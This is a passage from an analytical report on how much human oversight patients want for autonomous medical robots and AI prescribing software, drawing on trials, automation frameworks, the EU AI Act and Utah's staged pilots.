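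Still, this is strong evidence that many patients will accept a robot for a task that sounds alarming. The main doubt is about who agreed to try it. Luuk Giesen, the lead author and the manufacturer's chief medical officer, explained in a podcast on Clinical Chemistry's *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (2026) that staff approached patients who had come in for a blood test. He said that "the far majority" were willing, but gave no figure for the Dutch patients. If everyone who refused wanted a person, and a is the share who agreed, then

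share of all patients who prefer a person = 0.18a + (1 − a)

The share would be 26% if 90% agreed and 43% if 70% agreed. Dark Daily, a laboratory news service, also reports that several of the researchers work for the manufacturer or own a stake in it.

Patients also gave these ratings to a robot that had a helpful person nearby. Giesen sees the supervisor's job as comforting, reassuring and monitoring patients and helping them with the technology, and he thinks patients should always be able to choose a human instead of a robot. A patient who felt calm because somebody was talking to her might not feel calm if that person were busy with two other robots.

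US evidence doesn't yet show whether patients' preferences hold after they meet the robot. In a test at the Mayo Clinic, 86% of 78 outpatients were willing to let the robot draw their blood. But Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device* describes the robot they met as "non-functional" and "non-invasive", so they had no needle to react to. In a later Mayo study that involves real blood draws, each robot will probably have its own supervisor, according to Albert, a journalist who covers laboratory medicine. That is closer supervision than the manufacturer plans for everyday use.

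In a Chinese study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a different robot and a nurse each drew blood from the same 154 volunteers, ten minutes apart. Ninety found the nurse's draw more painful, 17 found the robot's more painful and 47 noticed no difference. Afterwards, 108 volunteers (70%) were willing to use the robot again. Of the other 46, 17 said the robot hurt more and 29 said it took too long (about 205 seconds, compared with 52 for the nurses).

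Wang and colleagues report that people who refused to try the robot gave quite different reasons, including reluctance to accept new things, not being able to talk to staff, and fear that a failed draw would cause trouble afterwards. The volunteers may have shared these worries and lost them once the needle was in. Or people with such worries may not volunteer, and so never get the chance to be reassured by trying the robot. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. The research team's affiliations also included the robot's manufacturer.

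There is less evidence on other robots that touch patients. Jercich mentions SwabBot, a robot in Singapore that lets people start and stop their own nose swab, but gives no patient ratings. Because patients have this control, even a favourable rating would not show that they would accept a robot they could not stop. Jiang and colleagues report high willingness to repeat a robotic ultrasound scan, but an expert steered those scans remotely, so the finding does not show how patients would feel if the robot chose the probe's path.

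### When the therapist leaves

*Unsupervised robot-assisted rehabilitation after stroke* (Devittori, Dinacci and colleagues, 2024) is a rare study in which researchers asked the same patients for their views before and after withdrawing the supervisor. Thirteen inpatients at a Swiss clinic used a tabletop robot that exercises the hand and forearm, and after each session they rated it by choosing one of five faces.

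| Phase | Where the therapist was | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | With the patient, explaining the robot | 3.8 |
| Week 2 | In the room, helping only if needed | 3.8 |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | Absent | 3.5 |

The differences were not statistically significant. A separate usability score rose from 79.8 to 85.0 out of 100 after the therapist left, but that change was not significant either. With so few patients, the study could easily have missed a modest drop in satisfaction, but it rules out that most people would find the robot intolerable without a therapist.

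The patients' behavior is more persuasive than their ratings. Training without the therapist was voluntary, and those who completed both weeks of it averaged six hours. They had a suggested time slot on weekdays, which probably helped, and they trained less at weekends. But Devittori and colleagues did not report asking whether patients would have liked the therapist to stay, and patients could have valued the extra exercise while still wanting somebody there.

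A therapist used a checklist to decide when each patient was ready to train alone, and 12 of the 13 eventually were. The other patient often pushed so hard on the handles that the robot locked them, and then somebody had to help him. The study had excluded people with severe arm pain or with moderate to severe problems with language or thinking. There were no adverse events, but because only 12 patients trained alone, the true rate could still be as high as 22% of patients (the upper 95% limit). The trial supports letting selected patients train without a therapist after practice, on a robot that can stop itself.

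It also took place in a clinic, where staff were in the building even if nobody was watching. Other researchers have tested similar robots in patients' homes. In *Feasibility of post-stroke hand rehabilitation supported by a soft robotic hand orthosis*, eight people with long-standing effects of stroke had nine supervised sessions over three weeks, then trained unsupervised at home for two weeks. In *The facilitators and barriers to home-based robotic rehabilitation in India*, patients used a hand robot at home for four weeks with a caregiver's help. Most preferred this to outpatient training because it was flexible and saved them travel.

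Patients who train without a therapist may still have someone with them. *Combining soft robotics and telerehabilitation for improving motor function after stroke* reviews earlier home trials, in some of which a caregiver had to fit the device onto the patient's hand. A family member who does this can also see when the patient is in pain, so these trials may have replaced professional oversight with family oversight. *Technology-Assisted Rehabilitation Gym for at-home Training (TARGeT) for stroke survivors*, a 2026 protocol, plans to test a portable successor to the Swiss clinic's robot in patients' homes. The trial could usefully record who else is present during each session.

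### Does experience change minds?

The trial results fit two explanations. Patients may have had unfounded fears that disappeared once they met the robot, or the trials may have attracted people who were never very worried and may have kept a helpful person nearby.

There is some direct evidence that opinions can change. Watkins and colleagues describe a Swiss survey at a live demonstration of a spine robot, where the share of people who would prefer a hospital with such a robot rose from 50.5% to 64.5%. However, these people were not having surgery, and a demonstration is meant to impress its audience. The boy with the number-game robot Kiwi also lost his fear, though with a parent's help. Both cases suggest that familiarity matters, but they don't show that people wanted less oversight afterwards.

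Selection and supervision can explain many of the high ratings, but probably not all. Even if 30% of the Dutch patients had refused the blood-drawing robot, more than half of everyone approached would still have preferred it or had no preference. The Swiss stroke patients kept training after their therapist had left. Experience probably makes many people comfortable with robots for routine tasks, though the size of the effect is unknown.

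Experience could also turn people against a robot. In the Dutch trial, the robot's first attempt failed in about 90 patients, and their views would be more informative than the average. If most of them still accepted the robot, acceptance would be fairly robust. But if most wanted a person next time, acceptance would depend on the robot's success rate, and a hospital with a worse robot or patients with more difficult veins could not expect the same ratings.

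Changes in preference matter more when a patient will meet the robot often. Someone having a gallbladder removed will go through it once, so her preference beforehand is the one that counts, provided she understands the robot. A stroke patient may use a therapy robot every day for months, so it would be odd to supervise her sessions in the tenth week according to what she said before the first.

### Following patients over time

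Blood tests would be a practical way to study whether preferences hold, because some patients need one every few weeks. Before each patient's first robotic draw, researchers could ask her what she thinks the robot does, how likely she thinks it is to hurt her, and whether she wants a supervisor beside her or would share one with two other patients. They could then assign supervision at random and repeat the questions after the first, fourth and tenth draws. They should also ask the opening questions of people who refuse the robot, and report how many refused.

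The study would have to track individuals as well as averages. Suppose 80 of 200 patients want their own supervisor at the start and 80 want one at the end. They could be the same 80 people, or 40 could have stopped wanting a supervisor while another 40 started. In the second case, a hospital could not rely on a patient's first answer when planning later visits.

Some people will change their answers for no particular reason, so the researchers also need a comparison group whose blood is always drawn by a person. If 10% of that group and 30% of the robot group changed their answers, the robot would account for roughly 20 of those 30 percentage points.

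Patients who dislike the robot are likely to leave the study, which can make acceptance seem to grow. If 20 out of 100 patients want a person and half of those 20 drop out, the share who want a person falls from 20% to 11% without anyone changing their mind. The researchers would need to contact the people who left, and record every failed blood draw and every time a patient stopped the robot or called for help.

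At the later visits, patients should also be able to act on their preferences by choosing between an immediate blood draw with a shared supervisor and a 15-minute wait for a supervisor of their own. Some might say they want their own supervisor but never wait for one, and a questionnaire alone could not show the hospital that difference.

Few surgical patients could take part in repeated trials like this. Researchers could still ask them how much oversight they want at three points: at the first consultation, after an accurate explanation of what the robot does, and after recovery. Without the second interview, researchers could not tell whether a patient had changed her mind because of the operation or because she had learned what the robot does.

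## Turning preferences into levels of autonomy

Patients' preferences for oversight will sometimes conflict with the safety evidence. One workable rule is for the hospital to use the evidence to set a minimum level of oversight for each task and let patients ask for more. Someone who wants a nurse beside a harmless robot could then often have one, but the hospital could not leave a dangerous robot unsupervised just because most people in a survey said they wouldn't mind.

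The rule needs a way to set the minimum. Engineers have worked for decades on how to divide tasks between people and machines. Their methods help set this minimum, but give patients little or no role.

### Two methods for dividing the work

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens described the best-known method in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The designer picks a level of automation for each function separately, so a machine could gather all the information while a person makes every choice.

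The designer then checks whether, at the chosen level, the person may become overloaded, lose track of events, trust the machine too much or get out of practice. The designer also checks how reliable the machine is and how serious an error would be. If either check goes badly, the designer changes the level and checks again. Parasuraman and colleagues were fairly comfortable with automating information, but thought a machine should choose actions by itself mainly where mistakes do little harm.

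The human in their method is an operator, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. The method includes no one like a patient, who bears the consequences without operating the machine. A hospital could add patients' wishes to the second check, alongside the harm errors could cause, but it would have to decide for itself how much those wishes count. Sheridan, who had helped devise an earlier ten-level scale, remarked that people took its levels more seriously than he had expected, which is a reason to be cautious about any numbered scale of oversight.

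Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort whole tasks by risk and complexity. In their scheme, AI can do simple, low-risk tasks alone and work as a partner on complex, low-risk ones. Simple but risky tasks, such as dispensing medicines, need strict human checks. On risky, complex tasks, a person leads and the AI acts as a critic, for instance by giving a second opinion on a diagnosis. The scheme covers AI in general, and the role of critic has no obvious equivalent for a robot that lifts people out of bed.

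Afroogh and colleagues add the preferences of the people affected, including patients, as a further factor. They accept that patients may value a nurse's support even where an AI would diagnose just as well, but they give no rule for weighing a preference against a risk. They also write that when collaboration is effective, people have no justification for working entirely without AI. Taken literally, that would not allow a patient to refuse AI, and it contradicts their own advice to avoid AI for some medium-risk patients whose condition is very uncertain.

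Their grid also leaves out whether the person or the AI is better at the task. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did slightly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination gained 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Relative ability made more difference than the type of task. A hospital therefore needs test results for the particular robot before it can set a sensible minimum, whichever method it uses.

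### Five tasks and five levels

Suppose a hospital uses this scale, in which each level is stricter than the one before:

1. Someone reviews the robot's records afterwards.
2. A trained person looks after several robots, or one from outside the room, and can step in.
3. A trained person stays beside the robot and can stop it.
4. A trained person stays beside the robot and approves each important step before it happens.
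5. A person controls every movement.

To find the minimum level, staff score the worst harm they can reasonably expect, from 1 (brief discomfort) to 5 (death or permanent disability), and its likelihood, from 1 (hardly ever) to 5 (often), then multiply the two scores. A product of 4 or less gives level 1, 5 to 9 gives level 2, 10 to 14 gives level 3, and 15 or more gives level 4. A robot with too little testing to score stays at level 5 or does not do the task.

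Multiplying scores is crude. A robot that very rarely kills someone would score 5 × 1 and need only level 2, so the hospital might add that anything capable of killing a patient needs at least level 3. Then

level used = the higher of (minimum from risk, level the patient asks for)

All the scores below are invented to illustrate the method, including the patient's requests.

| Task | Severity × likelihood | Minimum | Patient asks for | Level used |
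|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering supplies | 2 × 2 = 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Measuring vital signs | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Drawing blood | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Lifting a patient | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cutting tissue | 5 × 3 = 15 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The level for supply delivery is easy to set, since neither the engineer nor the patient sees much need for a person. For vital signs, the patient asks for far more oversight than the risk requires, and staff should find out why. If she wants company, as some of the Catalan patients did, a nurse who visits after breakfast may suit her better than one who watches a robot take her temperature. Staff can write that visit into her care plan and run the robot at level 1.

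For blood drawing, level 2 is close to what the FDA authorised for Aletta, which allows one supervisor to look after three robots. A nervous patient might want her own supervisor on her first visit and accept a shared one by her tenth. She could not choose level 1, however calm she felt, because someone has to be there if she faints.

The patient's preferred level and the hospital's minimum conflict for lifting. The patient is undressed and would like the carer to wait outside the door, which is level 2. But a strap that slips can break her hip within seconds, so the hospital requires level 3 and the carer stays. The hospital can still protect her privacy by letting her choose which carer stays and having the carer cover her with a sheet and watch the straps. The manufacturer might also add a second strap. If that cut the likelihood from 3 to 2, the product of likelihood and severity would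 fall to 8 and the minimum to level 2, so the carer could wait outside.

The rule seems to set level 4 for cutting tissue, but it assumes that closer oversight never does harm. The error calculation for supervising surgeons showed that approvals can add mistakes if the robot is reliable enough. If good trials show this for a particular robot, the minimum should fall to level 3, and the hospital should stop offering level 4.

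Until staff have spoken to a patient, they can fill in the patient's column only by guessing her wishes from surveys of similar patients. Her own answer replaces that guess once she understands what the robot does. An informed patient can accept less oversight than most people want, down to the minimum.

A hospital has reason to stop her there, even if it may seem paternalistic, because its staff run the robot and are answerable for it, and she can't easily inspect it herself. At home, where patients can take more risks of their own, the minimum should mostly apply to the manufacturer, as limits on the robot's force and speed.

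### Setting the level step by step

A single level of autonomy for a whole procedure is usually too strict for some steps and too loose for others. Even a short task like drawing blood involves several kinds of work and more than one suitable overseer.

| Step | What could go wrong | Best overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking who the patient is and which tests she needs | The laboratory reports her results under another name | The patient, who gives her name, and a member of staff |
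| Choosing an arm | The robot uses an arm she has been told to protect | The patient, with advice from staff |
| Finding a vein | The robot picks a poor vein or one close to a nerve | Someone who can read the ultrasound image, possibly from elsewhere |
| Inserting the needle | She feels sharp pain or pulls away | The patient, with a trained person within reach |
| Bandaging and standing up | She bleeds or faints | A person in the room |

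The function and the person best placed to spot a problem both change from row to row. In the terms that Parasuraman and colleagues used, choosing an arm is a decision and inserting the needle is an action. Fainting may be a better reason to keep a person nearby than the needle, though the needle seems the more obvious step to supervise. A hospital that gave the whole procedure one level of autonomy could easily send the supervisor away as soon as the needle was out, when the patient might still faint.

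In surgery, the same approach could keep level 4 for deciding which tube to cut and use level 3 for closing the skin. The Vanderbilt patients drew similar distinctions and were most willing to let the robot control the instruments. More surprisingly, Wu and colleagues report that 32% wanted the robot to have a high level of control over taking their preferences into account, even though they could tell the surgeon themselves. Perhaps some thought a robot would never forget what they said.

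A remote operator is a good overseer for steps that depend on an image and allow time to think. When harm comes quickly, the test is whether

time to notice + time to react + delay on the connection + time for the robot to stop < time until harm

Suppose a lifting strap starts to slip two seconds before the patient would fall. A carer beside her needs 0.9 seconds to notice and 0.5 to press the button, and the robot takes 0.3 to stop, so it stops in time, after 1.7 seconds. With an equally quick operator elsewhere and a 0.4-second delay, it would stop after 2.1 seconds, which is too late. These numbers are invented, but a hospital can measure the real ones before deciding where the overseer sits.

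Whoever oversees a step also needs the authority to stop it. A healthcare assistant who notices that the robot is working on the patient's wrong arm can do little if only the doctor may interrupt. When the overseer changes between steps, the plan should name who takes over, because a remote operator and a nurse may each assume the other is watching.

### Consent and refusal

Patients can choose a level of oversight only if they know what the robot will do. Nearly all the Vanderbilt patients wanted to know how the robot would be used in their operation, and they compared this to being told that a trainee would take part. They also did not want to be among the first people a robot or its surgeon had treated. If patients are told only that the operation is robot-assisted, they won't know what the robot will do or how many people it and the surgeon have treated.

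A useful explanation follows the steps. For a blood test, it could be: "The robot finds the vein and puts the needle in by itself. Anna is trained to draw blood and is looking after this robot and two others. You can stop it with this button. If it misses, Anna will do it by hand, and if you would rather she did it from the start, the wait is about ten minutes." This takes half a minute to read aloud, and from it the patient learns who is in charge, how far away that person is, and how long she would wait if she refused the robot. For surgery, she would also need to know the robot's failure and complication rates, how often this team has used it, and who would finish the operation if it stopped.

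Staff should let patients refuse some of the robot's tasks or set conditions on its use, without having to refuse the whole procedure. A patient might accept the robot for holding an instrument but not for deciding what to remove, or accept everything as long as the surgeon stays in the room. She should be able to refuse beforehand without giving a reason, and to change her mind during the procedure if she is awake. If she will be under anaesthetic, the surgeon should record her choices first. Agreeing to one level of oversight doesn't mean she has agreed to less, so if the supervisor is called away, the robot should wait or somebody should ask her again.

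A right to refuse a robot means little if the only alternative is no care. The case for offering a human alternative is strongest when patients need the treatment, cannot reasonably get it elsewhere, and the robot would touch or cut them. A hospital that uses a robot for blood tests should keep enough staff who can draw blood by hand. It needs them anyway for patients in whom the robot can't find a vein. The wait for these staff should also be short enough that patients don't agree to the robot just to get home sooner.

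If a patient doesn't want a robotic supply cart in her room, a porter who brings things to her bedside is a sufficient alternative. If the hospital's surgeons no longer do an operation by hand, the alternative to robotic surgery may be a referral elsewhere. In an emergency when only a robot is available, staff may have to use it on a patient who cannot answer. If they know that she refused it earlier, they should respect the refusal, as they would for any other treatment.

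### Legal duties in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act most explicitly requires human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it.

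Article 14 does not yet apply to healthcare robots. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems when it amended the AI Act in May 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, a group that included medical devices in the original Act. The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards, which the standards bodies had twice failed to deliver on time. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management.

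Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. Makers of medical robots face additional uncertainty because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly. Article 14 might therefore apply to these devices in a different form.

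It would not cover every robot. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch warned in 2021 that the draft Act's list of high-risk uses included none in healthcare. That was a fair criticism of the list, but AI can also count as high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, as it would be in a surgical robot. The gap is wider for robots that are not medical devices. A talking companion for older people may come under a general standard for personal care robots, even if a nursing home later uses it to check on residents' health. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch feared that robots would be repurposed in this way without safeguards.

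The EU's medical-device rules, which already apply, contain no general right to a human overseer, but they require manufacturers to reduce risk first by safer design, then by protective measures such as alarms, and only then by warnings and training. A manufacturer should therefore not rely on a nurse with a stop button to make up for a defect it could have removed. Autonomy can also put a device in a stricter class. A device that treats patients goes into the strictest of the four if it also makes the diagnosis that largely determines the treatment, as closed-loop systems do.

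US device law has no general equivalent of Article 14. The FDA sets conditions for each device when it authorises it, which is why Aletta needs a trained supervisor. A hospital that left the robot unattended would be using it outside those conditions. The agency's September 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots describes what it expects from manufacturers but does not bind them. States decide who may practise medicine or nursing, so even when the FDA has authorised a robot, it may still be unclear whether a state allows a machine to do the job.

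None of these rules depends on how much oversight the patient wants. They set a minimum, like the one in the five-task example, and a hospital can still offer more oversight. If the law requires more oversight than the hospital's own risk score does, the legal level becomes the minimum.

### Staged oversight in Utah

Utah is testing a way to reduce oversight gradually, using software that prescribes acne treatments. Unlike a surgical robot, the software can't cut a patient if it makes a mistake. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review) that the service, from Nolla Health, has three stages of physician review.

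In the first stage, a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. The software then issues prescriptions on its own, and a doctor checks them afterwards each day, up to the 500th case. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week. Accounts of the middle stage differ slightly. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) says it covers 500 patients, which could mean 500 more, while *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) counts prescriptions rather than patients.

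The company has also limited the software to adults with mild or moderate acne and to approved treatments that go on the skin. Sunil reports that severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the software's output causes. This addresses one reason patients want a person in charge, which is to know whom to hold responsible.

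The first stage is short, at 100 patients. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases, so doctors might disagree with about four of the first 100. If the software made a serious error in 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in that stage (0.99¹⁰⁰). Over 500 patients, the chance falls below 1%, if the reviewers recognise the errors they see. In the last stage, a 10% sample would have only a one in ten chance of including any particular wrong prescription.

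Daily review also comes after the patient has received the prescription. This is probably acceptable for an acne cream, because a patient with irritated skin can stop using it. But a surgeon who reviews a robot's cut the next morning can only protect later patients. A hospital could copy Utah's stages for robots that deliver supplies or measure vital signs. For a robot that cuts tissue, a surgeon in the later stages could approve fewer steps but would still have to be present, rather than only review the work afterward.

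The stages described also depend on how many patients the software has treated, with no stated error rate that would stop it from advancing. A hospital should set one in advance, and return to the stricter stage after a software update or a serious error. The stages also don't depend on what patients want. The 50th patient gets a doctor's approval but the 501st, who may care about it more, does not. People do choose to sign up, and those who want a doctor can go to one if they can find and afford one.

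Utah's earlier pilot shows what can happen if a state leaves out clinicians. In January 2026 the state allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions with AI. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Patients whom the software turned down could get a free video call with a doctor, but this option was not meant for patients who didn't want to use the AI. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the programme immediately. Its members complained that the state had not consulted them, and warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years if nobody reassessed them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the 14 members signed the letter. Nolla Health, by contrast,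 worked with the medical board before its own launch.

The acne pilot may also face a problem under federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. A hospital that tried staged oversight with a robot would face the same questions, and a robot that touches patients is much more clearly a medical device.

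### Cost, access and minorities

Letting patients ask for more oversight takes staff time, but only for the patients who ask. In the ward with 30 patients, a nurse who accompanied every round of vital signs would spend 3 hours 45 minutes a day. If six of the 30 ask for a nurse, she spends 45 minutes and the ward still saves three hours. Requests would take much more staff time in surgery, but the minimum oversight there is already high, so few patients could ask for anything stricter. Some patients will ask for more than the hospital can provide, so it will have to ration oversight, perhaps by giving priority to people who are frightened, very ill or meeting the robot for the first time.

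Charging for extra oversight would be an easier way to ration it, but a bad one, because richer patients would get the nurse and poorer patients the robot, regardless of what they wanted. The Hungarians who offered an average of €179 to have a surgeon do most of their hip operation show that some patients would pay. Hospitals can avoid this inequality by treating reasonable requests for oversight as part of the care, as they do requests for an interpreter.

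Differences between places are harder to remove. Nolla Health defends its service partly by saying that about one in three Americans lives somewhere with too little healthcare. A patient there may have to choose between software and nothing, so a strict minimum level of oversight could leave her without care. But a lower minimum for poor or remote areas would mean testing less-supervised machines on the people with the fewest alternatives. It seems better to keep the minimum and find a cheaper way to meet it, such as having one remote specialist oversee the slower steps at several small hospitals. If a service still has to operate with less oversight than a city hospital, it should tell patients so and report its results separately.

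A hospital that turns the most popular survey answer into a rule can also harm patients who disagree with it. If 80% of patients are content with an unaccompanied robot, using one for everyone fails the other 20%. Requiring a person to be present every time would fail patients who want to wash without a stranger watching. The hospital should therefore follow each patient's own answer wherever the minimum level of oversight allows it, and use the survey result only as a default for patients who have no view.

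Staff should not guess that answer from someone's background either. Wu and colleagues found no significant link between overall willingness and any demographic or clinical characteristic. With 50 participants, they could have missed quite large differences, but they found no basis for assuming that an older woman will refuse the robot or a young man will accept it. Some participants thought other patients might refuse for religious reasons, and a nurse would have to ask to find out.

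The minimum can be unfair to minorities, because it depends on who took part in the tests. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch recommend that designers account for diversity, since robots can worsen existing biases. If the lifting robot's trials included nobody over 120 kilograms, its likelihood score of 3 does not apply to a patient who weighs 150. The robot should get closer oversight when it lifts her until the manufacturer has tested it on people her size, and staff should tell her that the reason is a gap in the testing.
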